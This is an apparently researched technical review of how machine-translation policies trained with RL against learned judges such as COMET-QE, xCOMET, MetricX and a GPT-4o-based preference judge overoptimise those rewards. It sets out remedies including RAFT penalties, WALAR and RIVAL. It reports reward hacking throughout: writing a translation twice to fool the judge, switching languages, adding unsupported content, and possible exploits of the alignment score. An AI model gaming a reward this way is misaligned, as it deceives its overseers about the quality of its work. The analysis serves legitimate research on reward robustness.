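The penalty changed the score by less than 1 point in seven of the 12 combinations. It helped most in the three NLLB runs that had collapsed, where it raised the score by 14 to 26 points. Eight runs ended above their starting point even without the penalty, so a QE reward did not always ruin the policy. In one setting, training with the penalty raised BLEURT but lowered the QE reward, which suggests that much of the reward in the unpenalised run had come from errors.

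The penalty also seems to have made English→Chinese translations worse. BLEURT was 0.1 to 1.0 points lower with the penalty than without it for every judge and both policies. The strict length limit may have excluded good translations, though He and colleagues did not test other limits.

As a check on the metrics, professional translators compared the penalised LLaMA-2 policy with the same model before RAFT. They judged the trained policy's output better or equally good in 92.5 per cent of cases for English→Chinese and 87.3 per cent for Chinese→English, and preferred the starting model in the remaining 7.5 and 12.7 per cent. Because ties count in the trained policy's favour, training that changed nothing would have scored 100 per cent. The figures are therefore good evidence that the training rarely made translations worse, but weaker evidence of how much it improved them. The comparison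 left out the unpenalised policy and the language pairs where the collapse had occurred.

### The shape of the curve

Outside translation, too, quality often rises and then falls as the reward climbs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting that let them collect many quality scores. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its score counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The tasks were general written instructions, not translations.

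For reinforcement learning, the true quality followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and $R$ is the gain in quality since then. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$ to zero gives the peak:

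$$d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^{*})=\beta d^{*}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, values invented for illustration, quality peaks at $d=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79. Further training erases the gain by $d=e^{2.5}\approx12.2$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the peak to $d\approx2.7$ and lowers the gain to 1.36. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly varied with the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ shrank as the model grew. A larger reward model therefore let the policy train for longer and reach a higher peak, but quality still fell after the peak.

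Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. Well-behaved random noise in the judge's scores would not explain the fall on its own, because selecting for a high score would still raise true quality, just by less than the score suggests. The German answer to a request for English fits their explanation well, since people rating translations into English probably saw very few like it.

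In their runs, a KL penalty did not improve the quality that a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The rules in RAFT, by contrast, change which outputs score well, so they can raise the peak quality.

Nobody has shown that the formula fits the translation runs. The plots by He and colleagues show BLEURT against the reward, not against $d$. RAFT repeatedly selects the best of several samples, and Gao and colleagues found that a single selection of this kind follows a different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. Their reinforcement learning formula always begins with a rise and is unreliable near zero, so it is little help in describing a run that gets worse from the start. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)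 found that the formula also described methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

### When learned metrics mostly helped

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) also used COMET-QE as a reward but saw no collapse. They trained T5-Large, an older text-to-text model, with PPO. They also used COMET-QE to filter the training data, keeping the 500,000 highest-scoring of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The table shows their English→German results.

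| Training data | Stage | COMET-QE | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Before RL | 39.5 | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| Unfiltered | After RL | 42.4 | 34.21 | 85.6 | 74.8 |
| Filtered | Before RL | 42.0 | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 |
| Filtered | After RL | 44.7 | 35.96 | 86.7 | 75.9 |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that filtering lets reinforcement learning work properly, and on filtered data BLEU rose along with the reward. But with or without filtering, reinforcement learning hardly changed BLEURT, the learned metric least tied to the reward. Filtering alone raised BLEURT by 1.2 points. They collected no human ratings, so the safest conclusion is that the reinforcement learning did no visible harm.

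One reason may be that reinforcement learning did not raise the reward very far. The same study also sampled 100 translations per sentence from the model trained on filtered data and kept the one COMET-QE scored highest, with no further training. COMET-QE rose from 42.0 to 53.8, more than four times the gain from reinforcement learning, while BLEU fell to 31.46 and BLEURT stayed at 75.9. For English→French, the same selection cut BLEU from 35.62 to 29.99 and BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2. COMET-QE therefore had weaknesses that the policy trained with reinforcement learning had not exploited.

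*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) later tried to give the policy more precise feedback by rewarding each word separately. It used xCOMET, which can mark the erroneous words in a translation and grade each error as minor, major or critical. A word earned 8 if correct, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. Google's TranslateGemma models also use span-level rewards.

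For NLLB on English→German, this raised BLEURT from 76.35 to 77.60 and a newer version of CometKiwi from 72.57 to 75.16, while BLEU slipped from 43.07 to 42.63. More strangely, on English→French, BLEU rose by almost a point but chrF fell from 67.59 to 60.07. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the policy was optimising words at the expense of characters. That isn't very convincing, since correct words consist of correct characters. Finding the cause would require comparing the outputs.

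The choice of reward values also mattered. With the usual MQM penalties of 0, −1, −5 and −25, the English→French policy did not improve on COMET. Rewards of 25, 5, 1 and 0 made it much worse, lowering COMET from 86.01 to 82.20. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt jumps between values. Length may also play a part, though they did not test this. A policy can collect more reward by adding words if every word earns a positive reward, while no translation can outscore an empty one if the best possible word earns zero. They note that PPO's clipping helps limit the advantage of long outputs.

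Unlike the 2023 work, this study included human scores. Two professional translators rated 200 English→German segments from 0 to 100:

| Training | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| With preference optimisation (CPO) | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| With RL, one xCOMET score per sentence | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| With RL, word-level xCOMET rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human translation | 76.0 | 60.0 |

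Both kinds of reinforcement learning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning with both translators, but word-level rewards had no clear advantage over sentence-level ones. In a second test with longer texts and a stronger policy, word-level rewards averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than sentence-level rewards.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse translations, and here xCOMET scores determined which was better. The trained model improved on three learned metrics, xCOMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi, but its BLEU and chrF scores fell, and both translators scored it below the model it started from. The evidence is thin, because the second translator's scores for the two models differ by only a point.

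Several differences could explain why these studies avoided the collapse that He and colleagues saw. Both concentrated on English, German and French, while the worst failures occurred with Ukrainian and Czech. The 2023 study generated its training outputs by beam search, so a rare fault was unlikely to appear and earn a reward. RAFT samples eight candidates and trains only on the one with the most extreme score. The policy's architecture alone does not explain the difference, because the word-level study used the same NLLB model that collapsed under RAFT. A weak starting point does not explain it either, since LLaMA-2 began slightly below NLLB on the low-resource pairs and improved by 11 points without any penalty. No study varied these factors one at a time.

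### What the rules cannot catch

A rule stops only the errors that someone thought to list. The German hotel review from the BLEURT experiments would pass the language check for any English→German sentence, and would pass the length check if the source were a suitable length. A translation with a wrong surname or a missing "not" would pass both checks.

The NLLB runs with UniTE-MUP on high-resource pairs may be a real case of this. Even with the penalty, average BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 60.5 while COMET rose from 76.5 to 77.1. He and colleagues suspect that the policy had found errors that the rules did not cover. They did not identify those errors, so this remains a guess, but it is what one would expect when training continues to reward high scores, because after a rule blocks one fault, the policy can still gain reward from the next most rewarding one.

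The penalty also suits RAFT better than other algorithms. RAFT uses it only to exclude a candidate from selection, so it can be infinite. GRPO uses every candidate's score, so the penalty has to be finite, and a large one hides the quality differences among the other candidates. In a group of four with one penalised candidate, that candidate's advantage approaches −1.73 as the penalty grows, and the other three all approach +0.58, however much they differ in quality. He and colleagues had a different problem with minimum risk training, which overoptimised without a penalty and did not converge stably with one.

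Finally, language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little data. For those languages, the off-target rule could accept outputs in the wrong language or reject correct ones. Later work on low-resource translation has combined language and word-alignment checks in the reward.

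## Errors that xCOMET and MetricX reward in low-resource translation

Low-resource languages have little human-translated text, so a QE judge may be the only usable reward for them. Earlier work by He and colleagues guarded QE rewards with a length limit and a language check. In *Mending the Holes* (2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues kept a language check but replaced the length limit with a comparison of individual words. They trained their method, WALAR, on source sentences alone, across 1,016 translation directions.

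### Five kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues examined two scalar judges, xCOMET and MetricX-24, both of which can score a translation with or without a reference. They report xCOMET from 0 to 100 and MetricX from −25 to 0. The MetricX scale follows MQM, so −1 corresponds roughly to one minor error and −5 to one major error. Policies trained on a QE score alone failed in five ways:

- They wrote the translation twice, which Liu and colleagues call a self-generated reference.
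- They paraphrased the source in its own language.
- They translated into the wrong language.
- They added content.
- They left content out.

One example is an English sentence about USA Gymnastics, which the policy should translate into Chinese. The judges scored four faulty outputs without a reference:

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |
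| Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an added clause | 81.06 | −2.05 |

(The paper prints the paraphrase's xCOMET score as −99.19, but the scale has no negative values, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.)

The two judges rank these outputs in nearly opposite orders. If the outputs formed a GRPO group, MetricX would push the policy towards the added clause and xCOMET towards the English paraphrase.

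The example doesn't include a score for a correct translation, so it can't show that a faulty output would beat one. But some of its scores are plainly too high. One source sentence says that Ring's founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. MetricX gave an English paraphrase −0.66, less than the penalty for one minor error. It gave −3.70 to a Chinese version saying the company's main business was attracting customers with doorbells, where an MQM annotator would surely have marked at least one major error.

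One of the five errors is the self-generated reference. In the printed example, the policy writes a translation, then a label meaning "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again. Liu and colleagues think the judge treats the second copy as a human reference, which the first copy matches perfectly. This is plausible because both judges learned to score with and without references by reading the texts joined into one input. A small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, made this error in every output after training on QE alone, but the 8-billion-parameter models never did.

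All the printed failures involve languages with plenty of data, such as Chinese, Spanish, Polish and German. The metrics' flaws are therefore not limited to low-resource languages, although exploiting them can increase a policy's reward more there.

### Why training enlarges the errors

A judge can have these flaws and still be good at comparing finished systems, which rarely produce outputs that expose them. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model built to cover more than 100 languages, produced 7.67 per cent of its test outputs in the wrong language before reinforcement learning and 92.43 per cent after training with MetricX as the only reward.

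Overrating 7.67 per cent of the outputs in an evaluation only inflates the system's average score, but in training an overrated error can spread, as it did in the RAFT runs. With eight candidates per source, 47 per cent of groups would contain at least one off-target output if such outputs occurred independently and equally often in every translation direction.

An off-target output also has to outscore the others in its group, which is easier when the policy writes the requested language badly. The starting model averaged −4.1 on MetricX when translating into English and −9.4 when translating into Swahili. The Swahili average is roughly −6.3 without the off-target outputs, which each count as −25. A judge that ignored the language would therefore rate this model's English about 2 points above its Swahili, and the policy could gain those points by switching to English without improving its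 Swahili. The estimate is rough, partly because the scores come from MetricX with a reference.

A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ didn't prevent the collapse. The run's average output length also fell from 83 tokens to 40, while human translations averaged 62. Liu and colleagues treat length as a measure of missing or added content. But language models often split low-resource languages into more tokens than English, so switching languages could shorten an output without omitting any content.

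### Three parts of the reward

WALAR combines MetricX with a word-alignment score and a language check:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] r_{\mathrm{qe}}(x,y)+\alpha\, r_{\mathrm{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{qe}}$ is the MetricX score computed without a reference, $r_{\mathrm{wa}}$ is the alignment score, and $y'$ is the translation with any passages in other languages removed. The weight $\alpha$ is 20.

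The QE score, MetricX-24, builds on mT5, a language model pre-trained on text in 101 languages. Liu and colleagues infer from this that it can judge low-resource translations reliably. That seems optimistic, because pre-training on text in a language is not the same as training on rated translations into it, and Lavie and colleagues found that automatic judges agreed poorly with people in low-resource languages. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes a successor with a new input format that clearly outperforms MetricX-24. But better accuracy on ordinary translations would not by itself rule out these flaws, since MetricX-24 was also among the most accurate judges of its year.

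**Word alignment.** An embedding model, BGE-M3, represents each word as a vector that depends on its context. A source word and a translated word align if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With $W$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, precision is $W/n$ and recall is $W/m$. Added words lower precision and missing words lower recall. The alignment score is their harmonic mean, F1, which simplifies to

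$$r_{\mathrm{wa}}=\frac{2W}{m+n}$$

*TAT-R1* (2025) had already used word alignment as a reward. It compared the alignments of key words with those in a human translation and also rewarded their order. WALAR counts every word and needs no human translation, but its alignment score has no term for order.

GlotLID, a detector for more than 1,600 languages, checks whether the output is in the requested language. If it isn't, the reward is −25, the worst possible MetricX score, with no credit for alignment. In early experiments, GlotLID often missed outputs that mixed languages. The alignment score made this worse because words copied from the source align very well with it. Liu and colleagues therefore added MaskLID to find passages in other languages, and removed them before computing the alignment score.

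Suppose the source is a ten-word English sentence and the policy writes a sixteen-word Swahili candidate. Seven words translate the source correctly, two are English words copied from it, and seven add content that isn't in it. MetricX gives this candidate −2, which is higher than the −3 it gives a sound ten-word translation in which nine words align with the source.

| Reward | Faulty candidate | Sound translation |
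|---|---|---|
| MetricX alone | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| With word alignment | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| With copied words removed as well | 9.7 | 15.0 |

Training on MetricX alone would reinforce the faulty candidate. The alignment score reverses the ranking, giving the sound translation 18/20, or 0.90, and the faulty candidate, with nine aligned pairs, 18/26, or 0.69. Removing the copied words leaves the faulty candidate with seven pairs and fourteen words, which lowers its alignment score to 0.58. If the policy had written the whole candidate in English and GlotLID had identified it as English, the reward would have been −25.

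At this weight, a 0.05 change in the alignment score counts as much as one MetricX point, or about one minor error, so the alignment term can easily outweigh the judge.

### Results across 1,414 directions

The training data were news sentences in just over twenty source languages, 250 for each translation direction. To avoid directions that were too easy or too hard, Liu and colleagues used only those in which the starting models scored between 1 and 20 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits all languages into word pieces with one fixed tokenizer. The method still depended on some human translations, which were needed to measure spBLEU and to choose $\alpha$.

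They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, and Google's translation model TranslateGemma-4B. They tested the models on FLORES-101, a benchmark with the same sentences in 101 languages, using 1,414 translation directions to or from English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. For evaluation, xCOMET and MetricX used the references, and any output that GlotLID classified as being in the wrong language received the lowest possible score. Both judges' averages cover only the languages they support.

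| Policy | spBLEU, before → after | xCOMET, before → after | MetricX, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | 54.06 → 57.90 | −11.79 → −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | 63.16 → 66.14 | −8.32 → −6.75 |
| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 → 19.49 | 64.97 → 71.34 | −7.42 → −5.40 |

Every average improved, and Liu and colleagues claim that their models beat LLaMAX, the strongest earlier language model of the same size. But the much smaller NLLB-200-1.3B still scored better than any of the three on spBLEU (24.32) and MetricX (−4.84), and nearly matched the best on xCOMET (71.24).

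A simpler method using the same reward sampled 32 translations per sentence and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the highest-scoring one. It achieved about 70 per cent of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU, reaching 18.82, but only about 36 per cent of its gain in xCOMET, reaching 67.27. Much of the extra gain from reinforcement learning therefore appears on xCOMET, a learned metric that shares several flaws with the reward. This is a reason for caution about the extra gain, but doesn't show that it is false.

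For LLaMAX, the improvement depended heavily on the target language:

| Translation into | spBLEU, before → after | xCOMET, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.24 → 32.56 | 88.67 → 90.44 |
| Russian | 21.48 → 22.45 | 80.51 → 82.39 |
| Chinese | 18.37 → 20.08 | 70.29 → 71.99 |
| Turkish | 12.23 → 18.02 | 65.10 → 73.36 |
| Swahili | 13.21 → 17.15 | 53.68 → 62.20 |

The large gain for Swahili may come mainly from the model answering in Swahili more often. GlotLID identified 83 per cent of the outputs as Swahili before training and nearly all of them afterwards. Since an off-target output scores zero on xCOMET, the average of 53.68 before training implies about 64 for the outputs that were in Swahili. The average after training is 62.20, so xCOMET shows no sign that the Swahili itself improved. The same calculation for spBLEU gives a modest rise, from 15.9 to about 17.

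For translation from English into all the other languages, the share of outputs in the right language rose only from 90 to 93 per cent, while xCOMET rose from 68.66 to 76.42. Most of the xCOMET gain must have come from higher scores on outputs that were already in the right language. These estimates are rough because the language figures and the xCOMET averages cover different sets of languages.

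Among the seven main target languages, Qwen3-8B gained most on all three metrics in Swahili, a language in which it had little ability. Its MetricX average there still rose only from −22.86 to −21.01, close to the bottom of the scale. Part of the difficulty may be that when all eight candidates in a group are in the wrong language, they all score −25 and the group gives no training signal. If a policy used the requested language 5 per cent of the time, this would happen in about two thirds of its groups.

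Some scores fell slightly in high-resource directions. Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points of spBLEU into English while gaining 0.9 on xCOMET, and TranslateGemma lost a little on both metrics into Hindi. Liu and colleagues also report gains for target languages that they left out of training, including languages that MetricX doesn't support and most languages written without spaces between words, which are harder to align word by word.

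### What each part contributed

In the ablation, Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with MetricX alone, then with the language check, then with the full reward. The first score in each pair is for translation from the seven main languages, and the second is for translation into them.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.73 / 18.81 | 65.73 / 69.46 |
| MetricX alone | 1.47 / 3.27 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
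| MetricX and language check | 12.38 / 13.71 | 70.84 / 72.95 |
| Full reward | 18.11 / 20.87 | 70.25 / 72.43 |

Training with MetricX alone as the reward made the model useless. Adding the language check reduced off-target outputs from 92.43 to 3.96 per cent, but left spBLEU below its starting point. Adding word alignment then raised spBLEU by 6 to 7 points. The paper calls the full reward best on both metrics, but xCOMET was slightly higher without alignment.

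Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU without alignment to added content. Average length only partly supports this. With MetricX and the language check, outputs averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 in human translations, and adding alignment reduced the average to 65. But the starting model averaged 83 tokens and had a higher spBLEU. Length alone can't explain the fall, so the policy must also have changed its translations in some other way. Someone would have to read the outputs to tell whether they lost meaning or used wording further from the references.

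The experiments with $\alpha$ show how much weight alignment needs. These are averages on the validation data:

| $\alpha$ | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

Most of the gain in spBLEU comes by $\alpha=5$, where xCOMET is also at its highest. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha=20$ because they trusted spBLEU more, arguing that learned metrics may be less reliable in low-resource languages and that training on one learned metric can inflate others. These are good reasons, but spBLEU rewards matching words and may undervalue a freer translation, so a weight of 5 or 10 might have been better for readers.

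The ablation doesn't include a run that uses MetricX and alignment without the language check. It also doesn't isolate MaskLID, so we don't know how much copying MaskLID prevented.

### Who rated the outputs

Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score translations from 0 to 100, with access to the reference translation. After training, LLaMAX's average rose from 57.25 to 67.03. In Gemini's instructions, 66 means a good translation with only minor issues, and they describe the trained model's average that way. But an average of 67 could equally come from a mix of excellent and poor translations.

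The reward included MetricX and GlotLID but not Gemini. GlotLID also determined which outputs counted as off-target in all the judge scores. If the policy had learned to write text that GlotLID misidentifies as the requested language, the language figures would not show it. Gemini might still detect such text, since it was also given the name of the language.

Native speakers compared LLaMAX before and after training in two directions, without knowing which model wrote which translation:

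| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani→Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English→Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Both results favour WALAR, and the Kannada result is strong. Azerbaijani was not even among the source languages used in training. However, the paper doesn't give the number of comparisons, so readers can't tell how much of the gap for Azerbaijani could be due to chance. Of the two directions, only English→Kannada is among the 1,414 tested, so automatic scores are the only evidence for the rest. The annotators didn't see translations from the run without word alignment, so their preferences can't show whether that part of the reward improved the translations.

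### Whether a policy can exploit the added parts

Copied words show that the alignment score also has exploitable flaws. MaskLID fixes this one but may create a smaller problem by removing words that should be copied, such as the drug name ZMapp in one of the test sentences. A translation would then lose alignment credit for those words.

Word-for-word translation is harder to catch. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a literal and an idiomatic translation, each also ten words long, and all ten words align in the literal one but only seven in the idiomatic one. The literal translation then earns 6 more points of reward for alignment, which is more than the usual penalty for a major error. MetricX would have to rate the idiomatic translation more than 6 points higher for it to earn the higher total reward. But the threshold for alignment is low, so loosely related words may still align, and the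 real gap could be smaller.

Repetition is another possible exploit. The printed formula counts aligned pairs and allows two copies of a word to align with the same source word. Repeating one word in a perfectly aligned ten-word translation would raise the alignment score from 20/20 to 22/21, which would add almost one point of reward. The average length of 65 tokens suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

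Liu and colleagues don't test for either exploit. The most suggestive evidence is the run with $\alpha=25$, where spBLEU fell by 3 points and both learned metrics also got worse. A policy that gave up quality for alignment would produce this pattern, but so would an unstable run. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

The printed examples of improved translations are mixed. In a Chinese-to-Swahili example, the starting model added a sentence about what scientists could learn from a comparison, and the trained model left it out. In a Chinese-to-French example, the trained model restored a detail the starting model had dropped, but translated "start-up" too literally as "entreprise débutante", where the human translator kept "start-up". In an English-to-Chinese example, the trained model dropped the words "in the field", an omission that the alignment score should discourage. These examples are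 too few to show how common such faults are.

The released code, LeiLiLab's *WALAR*, has separate switches for the alignment score, the language detector and MaskLID, so other researchers could run the missing ablations. To detect literal translation, they would also need people to judge outputs from models trained with different values of $\alpha$.

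## A preference-trained judge that fails as the policy changes

The rules that He and colleagues added to RAFT and the alignment score in WALAR corrected for a judge's mistakes without changing the judge. Another remedy is to retrain the judge on the policy's newer translations. *RIVAL* tried this on video subtitles with a preference-trained judge, which learns from comparisons between translations.

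### Learning from comparisons

For a source $x$ with a better translation $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, training under the Bradley–Terry model minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives the better translation 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The model then puts the probability of the correct preference at $\sigma(0.8)\approx0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. With the scores reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so the update would be more than twice as strong. Once the gap reaches 4, the probability is 0.98 and the pair has almost no further effect. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because only the difference counts. That suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

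Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, argue that training a judge on comparisons between translations suits human ratings better than regression, which trains it to predict each rating directly. On WMT's MQM data, annotators agree only weakly, with a Kendall's tau typically between 0.2 and 0.45 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). If a strict annotator gives two translations 60 and 70, and a lenient one gives them 75 and 85, regression has two conflicting targets for each translation, but both annotators agree on which is better. The benefit shrinks if different annotators rated the two translations in a pair, because differences in strictness can then change the order.

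The evidence for this is modest. Tan and Monz's metric, built on the same underlying language model as COMET-22, ordered 85.8 per cent of system pairs correctly on the WMT 2022 MQM data, compared with 82.8 per cent for COMET-22. That is a gain of 3.0 points, although their text gives it as 2.6. For translations of the same segment, the comparison that matters in GRPO, accuracy rose only from 54.5 to 55.4 per cent. The two metrics probably differed in training data as well as in loss.

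Training on comparisons alone was also unstable. The average score from a 2-billion-parameter judge drifted up to 17.18. Penalising scores outside the range from −3 to 3 brought the average down to 1.33 and raised accuracy, averaged over systems and segments, from 65.9 to 72.9 per cent. Tan and Monz suggest that the judge lowered its loss by raising every score, but raising them all equally would not change the loss, so the gaps between scores must have grown too.

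They also used their largest judge, with 9 billion parameters, in place of XCOMET to choose preferred translations for CPO. BLEU rose from 28.6 to 29.8 on the WMT 2022 test set, and COMETKiwi from 81.9 to 82.3. But the judge scored only three existing translations of each source, so the policy could not search for outputs that the judge overrated. Such outputs did exist. On ACES, a test set of translation pairs built around particular errors, the judge's reference-free version preferred a translation in the right language to one in the wrong language only about 52 per cent of the time.

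### A judge that knows GPT-4o from Qwen

*RIVAL* let the policy search for translations that the judge would score highly. Tianjiao Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. They transcribed real videos with speech recognition and had models translate the transcripts ten sentences at a time. They had no human translations, so GPT-4o wrote a "strong" translation of each text, and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they planned to train, wrote a "weak" one. They discarded outputs that were repetitive, empty or in the wrong language, and pairs whose two translations were too similar.

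GPT-4o's translation always counted as the better one, without anyone comparing the translations. *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (2024) had used a similar shortcut, treating human translations of books as the better ones.

The judge started from Qwen2.5-72B-Chat, about ten times the size of the policy, and was trained on 60,000 samples. The June 2025 version of *RIVAL* reports that the judge reached 99.5 per cent accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to how uniform the data were. The best judge in *ReMedy* reached 58.9 per cent accuracy on segment-level human preferences, though that test also counts ties. Telling GPT-4o's subtitles from Qwen's was evidently much easier than predicting which translation people would prefer.

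Li and colleagues then trained the policy with GRPO, using 16 candidates per source and no KL penalty. The reward kept rising and output lengths were normal, but the policy did worse than the same Qwen model fine-tuned directly on GPT-4o's translations. It also began adding content that was not in the source. In one clip, the speaker says that someone's flexibility is not bad and everything is still OK. The policy translated this and added "It's ok! It's great!", and the judge scored the result favourably.

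Li and colleagues tracked the gap between GPT-4o's translations and the policy's over 2,000 training steps. The gap kept shrinking according to the judge, but according to GPT-4o, which they also used as an evaluator, it shrank at first and then widened.

They attribute the failure to distribution shift. The only weak translations in the judge's training data came from the starting model, and as training changed the policy, its outputs became less like that data. The early improvement fits this explanation, because it suggests that the judge gave useful guidance while the policy was close to the starting model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem in scalar judges outside translation.

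But the curve would also fit a judge that had relied on superficial signs of GPT-4o's style from the beginning. Imitating that style could help for a while and then do harm. Checking the judge against human preferences on outputs from early and late in the run would help separate the two explanations, since a judge hurt by distribution shift should be less accurate on the later ones. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

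### Retraining the judge each round

The remedy treats training as a game between the judge $r$ and the policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\pi(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{strong}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The policy is trained to raise its own score relative to the strong translator's, while the judge is trained to separate the two scores. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The paper's version also includes a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, but the penalty's coefficient was zero in the runs.

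Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy translates the judge's source texts, and these outputs become the new weak translations.
2. A filter removes pairs in which the weak and strong translations are nearly the same.
3. The judge trains on the remaining pairs, along with some of the policy's outputs from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains against the updated judge, which now stays fixed until the next round.

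If the policy starts adding praise to its subtitles, those subtitles enter the next round as weak translations, and the judge can learn to score them below GPT-4o's without anyone having to spot the fault and write a rule against it. Including earlier outputs should also make it harder for the policy to return to an old exploit, although Li and colleagues did not test the method without those earlier outputs.

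For subtitles, GPT-4o rated each translation from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and stylistic consistency. Round 0 is the policy trained against the first judge.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average rating | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| Round 0 | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Round 1 | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
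| Round 2 | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

One update to the judge took the policy from below ordinary fine-tuning to above it. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain this, since the policy had been getting worse late in the run against the first judge. The second update then lost about a third of the gain, while COMETKiwi kept rising. (The paper prints identical completeness, coherence and style ratings for the starting model and round 0, so one of those rows probably contains an error.)

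The ratings are poorly suited to detecting the original fault, which was added content. GPT-4o was instructed not to deduct accuracy points for logically reasonable additions, and "It's ok! It's great!" might well pass. It was also given its own translations as references, and it rated its own translations an average of 4.00 out of 4. A policy trained to write like GPT-4o may do well on this test partly for that reason. COMETKiwi is more independent, but it isn't very sensitive to additions either. In Tan and Monz's results on ACES, it scored the correct translation above one with added content about 68 per cent of the time.

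Three volunteers also rated subtitles, and because their average ratings were close to GPT-4o's, Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can stand in for human raters. However, similar averages can hide disagreement about individual translations, and the paper reports no human ratings by round. Its significance tests give p-values of 0.04 or lower for every subtitle measure, but those tests would not detect a consistent bias in GPT-4o.

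### Adding a BLEU prediction

Li and colleagues blame the decline in round 2 on the huge number of possible translations, which a ranking signal alone does not constrain enough. They therefore gave the judge a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score against the strong translation. This prediction does not take the strong translation as input, so the policy can train on sources that have none. They preferred a prediction to BLEU itself because human references contain errors, and they expected a learned approximation to be less sensitive to those errors.

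They tested this on Chinese and English text from WMT:

| Training | English→Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | Chinese→English BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Ranking only, round 0 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Ranking only, round 1 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
| Ranking only, round 2 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
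| Ranking and BLEU, round 0 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| Ranking and BLEU, round 1 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| Ranking and BLEU, round 2 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

With ranking alone, BLEU fell after round 0 while COMETKiwi rose. With both signals, both metrics rose in every round and ended higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The BLEU gain is expected, since the judge was trained to predict BLEU. COMETKiwi, which was not part of the reward, ended only 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than with ranking alone.

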